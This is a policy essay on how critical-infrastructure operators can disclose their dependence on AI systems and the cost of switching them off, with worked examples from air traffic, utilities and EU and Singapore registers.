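# Disclosing dependence on AI systems and the cost of switching them off in critical infrastructure

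## What it means to depend on an AI system, and why the cost of stopping it matters

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems, such as electricity, water, payments and hospitals, whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health, the economy or national security. Many operators, the organizations that run these systems, now use AI systems from a supplier, meaning the company that provides the AI system itself or the model or cloud service it relies on. CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, pointed out in 2024 that operators had relied for years on AI tools to detect malicious activity in their networks. The newer tools are generative models and agents, which take actions on a user's instructions.

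An operator that hands work to an AI system may later have to take it back, perhaps because the system proves faulty or an authority orders a stop. A dependence disclosure is a document stating the operator's dependence on the AI system, its fallback, and what it would cost to stop or replace the system. Dependence here means how much worse the operator would perform a function if the AI system stopped and the existing fallback took over. The fallback could be staff, older software, a second model or a reduced service.

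Hardly anyone outside the operators currently has this information. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure*, which describes a project with the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that there is limited visibility of where operators use AI and how dependent on it they are becoming, and that no method for finding out has been widely adopted.

### Three roles for an AI system

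The mildest role for an AI system is to give advice. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, has an $875 million system called SMART that predicts congestion from about 200 streams of data, including weather and flight paths. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) reports that a team near Washington analyzes the data and sends recommendations to the FAA's command center, which relays them to controllers around the country for consideration, and people then decide what to do. The FAA maintains that this advice is separate from controllers' work, but MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that Representative Rick Larsen told a House hearing on December 1 that aviation labor groups were saying the opposite.

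In the next role, the AI system does the work and a person approves the result. Duke Energy, a large US electric utility, uses agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for parts of its interconnection studies, the engineering checks required before a new power plant or large customer can join the grid. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* reports that the agents prepare data and run analyses in simulation software the utility's engineers already used, while the engineers direct the studies and make the final decisions. AWS says the agents prepare data in hours, compared with about two weeks by hand.

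Waymo's cars drive with nobody at the wheel, and by November 2026 they were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Robotaxis are a borderline case of critical infrastructure. For power grids, which are a clear case, Verdantix's *AI In Grid Operations* finds that AI adoption is accelerating in forecasting and planning but real-time autonomous control remains limited.

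Even a fully autonomous system can be easy to stop if people have another way to get what it provides. When California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on November 11, after several had entered a construction closure, the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide and continued to operate on city streets. Passengers had other ways to travel. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) gives a contrasting use for full automation, balancing a grid's load within milliseconds, where people are physically too slow to act. An operator's staff can't be the fallback for that task, so only another automatic device will do, and without one the dependence is close to total.

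### Use, dependence and the two ways out

How much an operator uses an AI system is also a poor guide to how much the operator depends on it. Since November 10, SMART has covered all 22 of the FAA's en route control centers. But FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told the December hearing that the software runs separately from the systems in towers and control centers, and that controllers keep authority over the separation of aircraft. If SMART stopped tomorrow, planners could presumably go back to last summer's methods, such as closing large rectangular blocks of airspace around bad weather.

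The FAA's figures give a rough idea of the loss. In the first trial, around Washington, 180 flights took new routes with SMART's help. On average, each was 10 minutes shorter and burned 80 gallons less fuel. Losing the trial's total savings of 30 hours of flying and 14,400 gallons of fuel would matter, but air travel could absorb it.

A grid operator might run a tool only about once a year, to plan the order in which to re-energize lines after a large blackout. If the engineers who could draw up that plan by hand have retired, losing the tool during a blackout could add hours or days to the outage. A measure of dependence would therefore rank this tool far above SMART, even though a usage log would rank it far below.

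A documented fallback reduces dependence only if it works. On September 21, the day the FAA launched SMART, a circuit blew at its Philadelphia facility. Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that officials tried to switch to a backup line and found that a railway construction crew had accidentally cut it. The FAA had to pause flights in the Northeast. No AI system was involved, but a disclosure written that morning would have listed the backup line in good faith.

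There are two ways to stop using an AI system, and their costs can differ greatly. Switch-off means stopping the system and running on the fallback. The switch-off cost is the loss from running on the fallback instead of the AI system. It is meaningful only for a stated length of time, because staff who can cover for a day may not be able to do so for a month. Switchover means replacing the AI system with another that does the same work. Its cost is the money and time needed to bring the replacement into service, plus the losses during the transition.

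For Duke Energy, switch-off would presumably mean a return to about two weeks of manual data preparation. Switchover would mean finding another supplier's agents, connecting them to the utility's grid models and checking their results before any engineer relied on them. An operator could easily manage a weekend without its AI system but find switchover ruinous. Other operators cannot go an hour without a forecasting service but can easily replace it, because several suppliers sell nearly identical ones.

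Whether an hour of downtime matters depends on the maximum tolerable outage, the longest a function can be down before the harm becomes unacceptable. If that limit is two hours and the fallback takes six to start, the operator effectively has no fallback.

Shared dependence complicates all of these estimates. It occurs when many operators, or an AI system and its own fallback, rely on the same model, supplier or cloud. FAA's *SMART One Pager* describes SMART as a cloud-based platform, which is ordinary, but a second tool in the same cloud would be a weak fallback for it. Where many utilities rent one model, each may assume, when calculating its switch-off cost, that it can borrow staff or capacity from its neighbors. If the model were switched off for all of them at once, those neighbors would need the same help, and every estimate would be wrong.

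### Why a system that is easy to stop may keep running

Most discussion of stopping AI concerns the technical means. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Act, a bill before the US House, would require the largest developers to maintain those means and might also require them to move dependent services to a backup. The argument for disclosing dependence begins with the fact that, even if the switch works perfectly, someone still has to decide to use it, and that person will weigh the danger of keeping the system running against the damage done by stopping it.

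Suppose an authority suspects a fault in an AI system. Let *p* be the probability that the fault causes serious harm in the coming week, *H* the size of that harm, and *C* the cost of switching the system off for the week. If the authority simply compares expected losses, it should stop the system when *pH* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C/H*. If the possible harm is $1 billion and the switch-off cost is $10 million, a probability just over 1 percent justifies stopping. If the switch-off cost is $400 million, the authority should let the system run until the probability exceeds 40 percent. (The figures are invented, and the rule assumes that stopping removes the danger entirely and that nobody would learn more about the fault by waiting a week.) The switch works equally well in both cases, but the authority needs much more evidence to use it when the cost is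 higher. For a new kind of fault, that much evidence may not exist until after the accident.

The authority in the second case is right to wait, given its position. If anyone made a mistake, they made it earlier, while *C* was growing.

There are reasons to expect *C* to grow after deployment. Staff leave, and an operator with a working AI system has little reason to replace them. The remaining staff lose skills they no longer use. RAND Europe lists this among the risks that may emerge gradually and stay hidden until after a disruption. Operators also scrap old equipment because keeping two systems costs more than keeping one. The FAA is removing old equipment in a case that doesn't involve AI, its telephone lines. "We're pulling copper up and putting fiber down," Bedford said in FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, while also stressing the need for better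 redundancy.

Workloads can also grow because agents make the work faster. US transmission providers must meet federal deadlines for interconnection studies, and AWS says that demand for the studies is outpacing the supply of qualified engineers. If a utility takes on more studies than its engineers can finish without agents, it can no longer fall back on manual work, even if every engineer stays.

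The same may happen with SMART. It grew out of a project to replace the FAA's legacy traffic-flow system, and the agency is thousands of certified controllers short of full staffing. The FAA can still return to its older methods today, but it may not be able to in year eight of a 12-year contract, and it could write down a plan for that now.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may lose control gradually, through accumulated dependence and without a single decisive incident. They are writing about permanent human disempowerment, a far larger outcome than a utility stuck with a bad forecasting tool, but their qualification is useful at any scale. Delegation alone does not cause that loss, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The main thing to monitor is therefore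 whether replacement options remain available.

In *Load-Bearing*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on December 3, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that their remedies for dependence on AI are time sensitive and should be in place before changing course becomes "prohibitively costly". They expect AI to displace human labor gradually, which increases reliance on it and leaves people fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course. As a precedent, they cite utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. This precedent reasonably supports the claim that safeguards are harder to add late. It is weaker evidence about how soon it will become too late to change course with AI, which could take two years in one function and twenty in another.

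Requiring operators to state the facts before deployment is one way to apply that reasoning. The FAA case shows what tends to happen without such a requirement. The agency took SMART nationwide 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. Two weeks later, 24 House Democrats wrote to ask what performance data had justified the step. When Representative Hank Johnson pressed Bedford for the benchmarks at the December hearing, Bedford did not identify specific ones.

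### Is a high switch-off cost a bad sign?

A good objection is that a high switch-off cost may only show that the AI system does a great deal of good, in which case a rule that treats the figure as a warning would penalize the most useful systems. People depend on every technology that works. Stopping the electricity supply would be extremely expensive, and nobody counts this against electricity. Some in the security industry also worry about delay. *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, a commentary in SC Media, argues that official designation should not slow the deployment of AI that organizations depend on, and that the effort should go into planning for recovery.

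The objection is half right, and it is possible to say which half. Let *A* be the value of a function today with the AI system running, *F₀* its value on the fallback as it stood on the day of deployment, and *F₁* its value on the fallback as it stands now. Then:

switch-off cost = *A* − *F₁* = (*A* − *F₀*) + (*F₀* − *F₁*)

The first bracket is the value the AI system has added, and the second is the value the fallback has lost since. Take a water utility for which the three values are $10 million, $8 million and $3 million a month (again, invented figures). Its switch-off cost is $7 million a month, of which $2 million is improvement and $5 million arises because the utility can no longer do what it once did. A supplier might quote the full $7 million as proof of the product's worth, but that would count the utility's lost capability as a benefit.

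Even the $5 million is not all waste, because letting a fallback decay saves wages and maintenance. But the operator keeps the savings while its customers carry much of the risk. Hospitals, by contrast, keep backup generators because they depend on the electricity grid.

Nobody can measure *F₀* once the old staff and equipment are gone, which is probably the best reason to state the facts before deployment. But *F₁* in the same equation is only a forecast at that stage, and an operator has a strong incentive to forecast that its fallback will stay in good condition. If nobody updated the disclosure, its figure for *F₁*, the part that matters most, would go out of date.

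Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, offers a way to reconcile the two sides. He counts the net benefit of AI as its gains minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, and argues that well-prepared firms and countries could come out ahead of those that took an early lead. By that measure, a working fallback is part of what makes heavy use of AI worthwhile. The SC Media commentary is closer to this view than it first appears, because an organization can hardly plan its recovery without knowing what it would recover to.

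### Who would use a disclosure

The operator is the first reader of a disclosure, when it decides whether to deploy the system. It needs to know the switchover cost before it signs a contract, while it can still bargain with the supplier. It also needs to know the cost of maintaining the fallback, to compare with the promised savings. Small operators may struggle to produce either figure. CSET's workshop found that operators' resources varied widely and that companies were often unsure who internally was responsible for AI risk, which one participant called a "hot potato".

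An authority deciding whether to order a stop needs to know the cost of switching the system off for an hour, a day and a month, how soon the fallback can take over, and which other operators would go down at the same time. No single operator can supply the last of these. Authorities have begun to ask about dependence on AI. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a report that New York audited utilities' use of AI and cited risk in "growing dependency".

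The public bears most of the loss from a stop. For electricity, economists measure this loss using the value of lost load, which is the estimated loss to customers per unit of electricity not delivered. It can far exceed the price of the unit, so an operator that counts only its own lost revenue will understate the cost of a stop. People also need to know what service they would get on the fallback, and for how long, so they can prepare. For example, a dialysis clinic can make arrangements if it expects two days of reduced supply.

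These readers do not all need the same document. Filing means giving the disclosure to an authority in confidence. Publication means making all or part of it available to anyone, including people who might attack a substation that has no working fallback. The clinic needs the two-day figure but not the name of the substation.

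## What a disclosure should contain and how to gather the facts

The dialysis clinic and the authority would read different versions of a disclosure, but the operator has to gather the same facts for both. Before it can describe the consequences of stopping an AI system, it has to find out which of its functions depend on one.

A hypothetical electricity distributor with 500,000 customers uses one AI system for two jobs. The system forecasts the load on every line, and when a fault cuts off part of the network, it operates remote-controlled switches to isolate the damage and reroute power to as many customers as possible. If the system stopped, crews would have to work the switches by hand, which would take 20 trained staff beyond those normally on duty.

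On an ordinary day the network has two faults. Each cuts off 2,000 customers, and 1,500 of them can get power by another route during repairs. The AI system reconnects those 1,500 in about two minutes, whereas a crew would need about an hour.

The distributor can find its dependence in six steps:

1. List the essential functions.
2. Trace each function to every AI component that touches it, including components inside purchased software, at subcontractors, or in use by staff without approval.
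3. Record what the AI does in each function.
4. Name the fallback.
5. Ask whether the fallback needs the same model, cloud or staff.
6. Grade the dependence.

### Listing functions before software

Starting from a list of essential functions limits the search to the AI systems those functions depend on. An email assistant needs no investigation, because no essential function would suffer without it. Asking every department which AI tools it uses would be quicker, but it would produce a catalogue of software in which the email assistant and the fault-isolation system take up one line each.

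The usual mistake is to define functions too broadly. "Distribute electricity" involves nearly every system the company owns, so no single fallback or time limit could apply to it. "Isolate faults and restore supply by another route" is narrow enough to have both. People also tend to list what they did recently and miss functions they rarely perform. Re-energizing the network after a large blackout belongs on the list even if the last one was ten years ago.

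### Finding AI that nobody bought as AI

The distributor knows about its fault-isolation system because it signed a contract for it, but other AI comes built into ordinary equipment. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries issued voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that some devices now come with built-in AI and may need an internet connection to function. It advises operators to get explicit details of AI features into their contracts, find out where suppliers host the models, and keep the ability to switch those features off. For a disclosure, the most useful question to ask a supplier is whether the device still does its job with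 the AI feature disabled, and an operator can test the answer on one device in an afternoon.

CISA also recommends an inventory of AI components and any other components that rely on them. An operator that lists only the AI components will miss knock-on effects. In the invented distributor, the isolation function relies on the forecasting function, because the system checks the forecast to see whether a neighboring line can carry the load before sending extra power down it. If the inventory listed both functions without recording this dependence, a reader could wrongly conclude that the distributor could lose its forecasts and still isolate faults normally.

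AI used by subcontractors is harder to identify. Suppose a contractor runs the distributor's call center and uses an AI voice agent to take reports of fallen lines. The distributor did not buy that agent and may not know it exists. People in finance currently disagree about how far an operator should have to look. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for banks and other financial firms in Asia, told Singapore's central bank that covering AI inside suppliers' services would bring in a very wide range of suppliers, and proposed covering only AI that the institution itself procures. It also warned that a full register of every AI model, system and supplier feature could create an "immense operational burden" and discourage adoption.

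The complaint about burden is fair, but the proposed limit is a poor one for measuring dependence. If the voice agent fails during a storm, callers can't report live wires on the road, regardless of who signed the contract. EU finance rules already contain a better limit. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out the register that banks and other financial firms keep of their technology suppliers. For services that support a critical or important function, firms must record only those subcontractors whose disruption would impair the security or continuity of the service. Under that test, the distributor would disclose the voice agent but not the AI that the contractor uses to write its invoices.

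The third way AI enters an organization is through its staff. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior people at 27 Australian communications, energy and water operators about the use of AI without approval. All but one of the organizations reported it, and the exception credited early and comprehensive blocking of unapproved tools. Some interviewees estimated that 80 or 90 percent of people used AI this way. Users included administrators with elevated access, and one interviewee admitted preparing a technical report with unapproved AI. Unapproved use continued after employers provided approved tools.

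Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found no use in safety-critical work and no case of agents acting on their own. This is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence comes from what executives and managers knew or suspected, and the researchers note that it may under-represent what happens on the front line. Informal use can also create dependence even if it never touches a control system. If the distributor's planners have quietly used a public chatbot for two years to turn fault reports into switching instructions, the written procedure may no longer match what anyone does. A ban on the chatbot, or an outage at its supplier, would then slow the crews who are supposed to be the fallback.

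Staff will not admit to much unapproved AI use in a questionnaire. Network logs show which AI services people reach from work computers, but not from personal phones. It probably works better to ask a planner to do the task, with no threat of discipline, while an observer notes every tool they use.

Disagreements over what counts as AI and how to count agents tend to hold up an inventory. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), an information paper from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, notes that considerable ambiguity remains even under widely accepted definitions of AI. An operator measuring dependence can include the doubtful cases, because the loss to customers is the same whether a neural network or an old statistical model stops. ASIFMA asked whether several agents running on one underlying system need separate entries, which could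 make an inventory unmanageable. When the aim is to measure dependence, it is sensible to give one entry to all the agents that a single order or outage would stop, provided that the entry lists every function they serve.

### Recording the role and naming the fallback

An AI system may advise, prepare work for a person to approve, or act by itself. The official description often understates its role. A controller who approves 300 recommendations in a shift and rejects none formally makes the decisions, but may have stopped practicing the judgment needed for the fallback. Approval logs can show whether this has happened. Staff who change or reject a fair share of the output, and spend long enough on each item to have read it, probably still know how to do the work.

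An operator can also overstate its dependence by assuming it relies heavily on every system that acts on its own. Waymo's cars drive themselves, but passengers had other ways to travel when the freeway rides stopped. The disclosure therefore needs a separate entry for the fallback.

CISA advises operators to make sure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual work, and to include ways of bypassing or replacing the AI system in their safety and incident procedures. It also suggests setting performance and safety thresholds below which the operator returns to a non-AI system. This advice is sound, and a disclosure can use the thresholds directly. But the guidance also shows how easily people leave out the fallback. Its worked example is a fictional operator's assessment of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The assessment sets targets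 of 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs, and its stated risk is that staff might replace equipment too early. It doesn't cover how the operator would maintain the generator if the AI system stopped.

The most common bad answer to "what is the fallback?" is "manual". A usable answer states who would do the work, with what equipment, how much of it they could do and for how long. The distributor's answer, "hand switching by 20 extra trained staff", leaves out how many can work at once. To cover the work around the clock in 12-hour shifts, only ten would be on duty at a time, and they would work in pairs because switching high-voltage equipment alone is dangerous. The disclosure should therefore describe the fallback as five crews at a time.

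### Shared dependence

A fallback protects an operator only against failures that don't also take down the fallback. Suppose an AI system and its backup are each down 1 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together 0.01 percent of the time, or a little under an hour a year. If instead half of each one's downtime comes from outages at a cloud provider they share, both are down together at least 0.5 percent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. A table listing each component's reliability separately would be the same in both cases.

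A fallback can share dependencies with the AI system at several levels. A second AI system from a different supplier may run on the same underlying model, so an order to stop the model stops both. Two different models may run in the same cloud. The fallback's software may also need the AI system's output. At the distributor, for example, controllers check the AI system's load forecast before they let a crew send power down a neighboring line. Without that forecast, they would have to use last week's figures and leave a wider safety margin, so they would reconnect fewer people.

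Of these levels, operators most often overlook people, because software diagrams don't include them. The distributor's 20 extra staff might normally repair lines, so any hour they spend switching during a storm is an hour they can't spend on repairs. The same staff may also appear in three departments' emergency plans. The operator can check for this by combining the names from all its fallback plans into one list and looking for repeats.

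An operator can find most of the suppliers its own systems share by following each supplier chain down to a company that owns its own computers, doing the same for the fallback, and comparing the two lists. The EU register has a useful method for this. The European Commission requires financial firms to rank every technology supplier in a chain, with the company that signed the contract as 1, its subcontractor as 2, and so on. Two services with unrelated rank 1 suppliers may have the same company at rank 2 or 3.

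No single operator can see which suppliers it shares with the others. The distributor might plan to borrow crews from two neighboring distributors, but it has no right to inspect their supplier contracts. An authority that holds everyone's disclosures can match them, but only if all the operators name suppliers in the same way, so the EU register uses standard company identifiers. These aren't quite enough for AI, because one company may offer a dozen models and several resellers may offer the same one. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*, from MAS, describes inventories that sometimes also record the model version and the endpoints, which are the addresses where the bank's software reaches the model. With those two details, an authority could tell which operators would go down if one model had to stop.

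Matching also fails if the model's supplier hides what its own service depends on, because every disclosure from organisations that rely on that supplier will have the same gap. The authority will then have to ask the supplier.

### Grading the dependence

The final step is to grade each entry on these facts, so that a reader with 60 entries knows which ones to look at. Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has come closest to an official method. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* reports that most of the banks MAS reviewed rated the importance of an AI system by its impact, its complexity and the bank's "reliance" on it. In November 2025, MAS proposed guidelines that would make these three dimensions a minimum, according to *Singapore*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

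The information paper explains reliance as the autonomy that a bank gives the AI, or the involvement of people as a check on it. This leaves out the fallback, so reliance in this sense is not the same as dependence. MAS issued the final guidelines on October 7, 2026, and The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that risk assessments should consider the consequences of poor performance and the extent of the AI's autonomy. That is a reasonable way to judge how much damage a faulty system might do while it runs, but it can misrank systems by how disruptive it would be to stop them. A chatbot that answers a bank's customers with no human involved would score higher on autonomy than a tool that only advises engineers on restarting a grid. Yet the bank could replace the chatbot with a telephone number within hours, while the grid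 company might have nobody left who could do the work without the tool.

The guidelines address fallbacks elsewhere. Baker McKenzie lists contingency plans for high-risk AI and controls for retiring systems among the draft's expectations. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that under the final version an institution should consider limiting, suspending or replacing a supplier's AI if it can't bring the risks within its appetite. An institution can't weigh those options without knowing what each would cost. The guidelines take effect on October 7, 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Institutions may phase in the later parts until October 2028, so they still have time to record the costs alongside the inventory.

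For a dependence disclosure, a better grade compares the fallback with the maximum tolerable outage:

| Grade | Test |
|---|---|
| Low | The fallback starts within the limit and does nearly as well for as long as necessary |
| Moderate | The fallback starts within the limit, but performs noticeably worse or can run only for a limited time |
| High | The fallback starts too late, can't handle a foreseeable peak, or fails along with the AI system |
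| Total | No fallback exists |

A test tied to each function's own time limit would also help with a complaint about the Singapore draft. ASIFMA asked what "materially dependent" meant, but cautioned MAS against a fixed threshold that ignored each firm's circumstances. This test would give firms a definite rule while letting the limit vary by function, since a two-hour interruption may be harmless for one function and disastrous for another.

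The grade can still mislead, because it depends on conditions. The distributor would get "moderate" on an ordinary day and a worse grade in a storm. Where the grades differ, the disclosure should give both, and an authority should plan around the worse one.

### The fields

With the facts in hand, the operator can fill in the disclosure. Every field should help someone make a decision, and someone other than its author should be able to check it. These 13 meet both conditions:

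| Field | Decision it serves | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Function and people served | Which services to restore first and whom to warn | Compare with customer records, including people with medical needs |
| Role of the AI | How closely to watch the system, and whether staff still practice the work | Read logs of how often staff change or reject its output |
| Supplier chain | Whom to contact, and what an order against one supplier would stop | Read contracts and get written answers on model version and hosting |
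| Fallback and its capacity | Whether stopping is an option under present conditions | Run the workload of the worst recent day through it |
| Maximum tolerable outage | How fast a fallback the operator must pay for | Ask the people who would suffer the harm |
| Time to revert | Whether to call in staff before ordering a stop | Hold an unannounced call-out |
| Trained staff available | Whether to hire or train, and how long a stop can last | Compare training records with rosters and other emergency plans |
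| Last drill | How far to trust the entries on the fallback | Read the drill log, including what went wrong |
| Switch-off cost by duration | Whether to stop the system, and for how long | Recalculate it from the stated inputs |
| Switchover time and cost | Whether to sign, renew or leave a contract | Get quotes and compare them with past projects |
| Shared dependence | Whether operators can all stop at once or must take turns | Match suppliers, models and staff across disclosures |
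| Assumptions | How to adjust the figures when conditions differ | Change one at a time and see how far the total moves |
| Events that force an update | Whether the disclosure is still current | Compare them with staffing and software records |

Several of these entries are harder to fill in than they look. Operators are poor judges of the maximum tolerable outage on their own, because the harm falls on other people. The distributor may think its customers can manage for eight hours when one of them is a patient whose breathing machine has a four-hour battery. A water company would need to know how many hours of supply its storage tanks hold. The maximum should be based on how long the most vulnerable users who have no other protection can cope, and the entry should identify those users.

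Operators must measure the time to revert from the decision to stop the AI system until the fallback is doing the work. This includes the time staff take to arrive, which operators are tempted to leave out. They are also tempted to quote the figure for a weekday morning, so a disclosure should cover nights and weekends too. If operators might need hours to notice that the AI has gone wrong, they should estimate that delay separately, because an ordered stop wouldn't involve it.

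Unused skills fade, as CISA also warns, so a headcount is weak evidence of skill. "Trained staff available" should therefore count only people who have done the task recently, in a drill or for real, and not everyone who once held a certificate. The entry should also give the number likely to leave within the next few years, because a fallback that relies on five experts aged 63 will be lost when they retire.

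A disclosure should give the cost of switching the AI system off for an hour, a day and a month at a minimum, because the cost rarely rises in proportion to time. Crews tire, stocks run down and postponed maintenance starts to cause failures. If an operator gives only a daily figure, readers may multiply it by 30 to estimate the monthly cost, and the result will usually be too low. The disclosure should also separate the operator's expenses from its customers' losses, which for electricity should be priced at the value of lost load.

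The update events matter because the other fields go out of date. An annual review would miss a supplier replacing its model in February or a round of redundancies in March. Better triggers are changes that someone already records, which might include a new model version, a move to a new cloud, the removal of old equipment, a failed drill, or a fall in the number of trained staff toward the minimum the fallback needs. The staffing trigger should apply before the operator reaches that minimum, while it can still train replacements.

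### The EU bank register as a working model

Some of these fields already exist in a form that thousands of firms have to complete. The EU register consists of linked templates, and the one nearest to a dependence disclosure is B_07.01, which covers technology services that support a critical or important function. Its first four columns identify the contract, the supplier (by a code and the type of code) and the type of service. The other eight contain the assessment:

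| Field in B_07.01 | Permitted answers |
|---|---|
| Substitutability of the supplier | Not substitutable; highly complex; medium complexity; easily substitutable |
| Reason, if not substitutable or highly complex | Lack of real alternatives; difficulty of migrating or reintegrating the work; both |
| Date of last audit | A date, or 9999-12-31 if there has been no audit |
| Existence of an exit plan | Yes; no |
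| Possibility of reintegrating the service | Easy; difficult; highly complex |
| Impact of discontinuing the service | Low; medium; high; assessment not performed |
| Alternative suppliers identified | Yes; no; assessment not performed |
| Identity of the alternative | Free text, optional |

The design usefully separates the difficulty of moving to another supplier from the difficulty of taking the work back in-house, since a firm may find one easy and the other nearly impossible. Because almost every field is mandatory and most have a short list of answers, a supervisor can sort thousands of entries in minutes. The option "Assessment not performed" lets a firm admit that it has never made the assessment, which shows the supervisor where to send questions.

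B_07.01 lacks nearly everything a reader would need to test the answers. It doesn't record how much it would cost to stop or replace a service. Another template, B_05.01, records the annual expense for each direct supplier, but the price of a service is a poor guide to the loss from doing without it. B_07.01 also has no field for drill results, so a firm can answer "yes" whether staff rehearsed its plan last month or nobody has opened it since 2024. It has no field for staff skills either, and a firm can hardly judge whether reintegration would be easy or highly complex without knowing what skills its staff have.

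The three-point scale for the impact of discontinuing a service is also less informative than it appears. It doesn't specify how long the service is discontinued, though the impact may be low for an hour and high for a week. The European Commission also leaves each firm to define low, medium and high in a separate template, B_99.01, so a supervisor who counts the "high" answers across 50 banks is combining answers based on 50 separate definitions. Answers in hours and money would be harder to produce, but supervisors could add them up.

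In template B_06.01, the firm enters a recovery time objective for each function, which is the number of hours within which it aims to have the function working again. The entry does not show whether the firm has ever met this target. A firm enters 1 if the objective is less than an hour and 0 if it has never set one, so sorting the column from fastest to slowest puts the functions with no objective at the top.

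A more basic limit is that the register covers suppliers and isn't specific to AI. It would list a fraud-detection model supplied by an outside company. If the bank built the model itself, the register would list only the outside services the model relies on, such as cloud computing. Yet an in-house system can be the hardest to replace, particularly if the people who built it have left.

The EU's AI Act has its own register for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Annex VIII*, which lists the register's contents, was amended in 2026 but still includes nothing about dependence on a system or the cost of switching it off. A provider, the company that supplies the system, gives its contact details, the system's name and intended purpose, the components and functions it supports, a short description of its data and operating logic, any certificates, the countries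 where it is available, and instructions for use. The provider also states whether the system is on the market, in service, withdrawn or recalled. If a deployer, the organization using the system, must register, it gives its own contact details, those of the person submitting the information, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of its assessments of fundamental rights and of data protection.

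No field in Annex VIII covers fallbacks, dependence or the cost of switching a system off. The status field comes closest, since it would show that a provider had recalled a system. A hospital could learn from it that it had to stop using the system, but not how other hospitals were coping. Still, a dependence disclosure could build on the entry on supported functions and the link between deployer and provider.

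Of the two EU registers, the one for banks includes a rough assessment of what happens when a service stops but doesn't single out AI, while the AI register identifies the AI but has no such assessment. Singapore's inventories fall between the two. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* lists dependencies among the attributes in the 2025 draft, and *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* found banks already recording both upstream and downstream dependencies. A bank with that information has done much of the tracing but still needs the fallback, the times and the costs.

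### A specimen

The invented distributor's disclosure for fault isolation might read as follows. All the figures are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function and people served | Isolating faults and restoring supply by another route; 500,000 customers, of whom 900 use medical equipment at home |
| Role of the AI | Operates switches without prior approval, and controllers can override it; also forecasts the load on each line |
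| Supplier chain | Supplier A (rank 1), which runs its own model, version 4.2, in Cloud B (rank 2) |
| Fallback and its capacity | Hand switching by 20 extra staff; five two-person crews at a time on 12-hour shifts; each fault occupies a crew for 90 minutes |
| Maximum tolerable outage | Four hours, the battery life of the most common home breathing machine |
| Time to revert | 90 minutes on a weekday; three hours at night |
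| Trained staff available | 26 people who have switched by hand in the past year; seven will reach retirement age by 2029 |
| Last drill | May 2026, on a weekday afternoon, with six staged faults; average time to reconnect customers, 58 minutes; no drill at night or in a storm |
| Switch-off cost by duration | Extra customer-hours without power: 125 for an average hour, 3,000 for an ordinary day, 90,000 for 30 ordinary days and 540,000 for one severe storm; plus the wages of 20 staff |
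| Switchover time and cost | About 12 months; two possible suppliers, neither of which has quoted a price |
| Shared dependence | Crew-dispatch software also runs in Cloud B; controllers use the AI system's forecast to approve hand switching; both neighbors that would lend crews use Supplier A |
| Assumptions | Two faults on an ordinary day; 1,500 customers per fault reachable by another route; the AI system works as well in a storm as on a calm day |
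| Events that force an update | New model version or cloud; fewer than 24 trained staff; a drill average above 75 minutes; removal of any hand-operated switch |

The distributor has entered its switch-off cost in customer-hours (one customer without power for one hour) because its engineers can check those against fault records. To complete the entry, someone must put a price on the hours and add the wages. The distributor also left the price for switchover blank, which is a more serious gap, and an authority should ask why it signed a contract without knowing what it would cost to leave.

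The ordinary-day figure comes mostly from multiplication. If two faults a day each affect 1,500 customers, and each customer waits an extra hour, the total is 3,000 customer-hours a day. Across half a million customers, that averages about 20 seconds each. A distributor that calculated only this figure could honestly report that switching off its AI system would hardly matter.

Suppose the storm causes 60 faults in six hours, or ten an hour. Five crews, each taking 90 minutes per fault, can handle a little over three an hour. When the storm ends, they have handled 20 faults, and the remaining 40 will take another 12 hours. The last customers wait about 12 hours and the average customer about six, so the total is 60 × 1,500 × 6, or 540,000 customer-hours. One such night without the AI system would cause as many customer-hours of outage as six months of ordinary days.

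That figure is probably too high. Some repairs would be complete before a crew arrived to switch, and the AI system would find fewer alternative routes with so many lines down, contrary to the third assumption. The distributor could also call out all 20 staff at once as ten crews, which would cut the longest wait to about three hours, just inside the limit. But then it would have no rested crews if the storm lasted into a second day. It couldn't count on its neighbors for help either, because an order to stop Supplier A's system would leave them short of crews too.

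The distributor should therefore grade its dependence on the AI system as moderate in calm weather and high in a storm. An authority that had read this entry could order the system switched off on a calm day outside the storm season with little hesitation. During the storm season, it would want to check the forecast first, and it might tell the distributor to bring in the extra crews before the shutdown.

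## Estimating the cost of switching the system off

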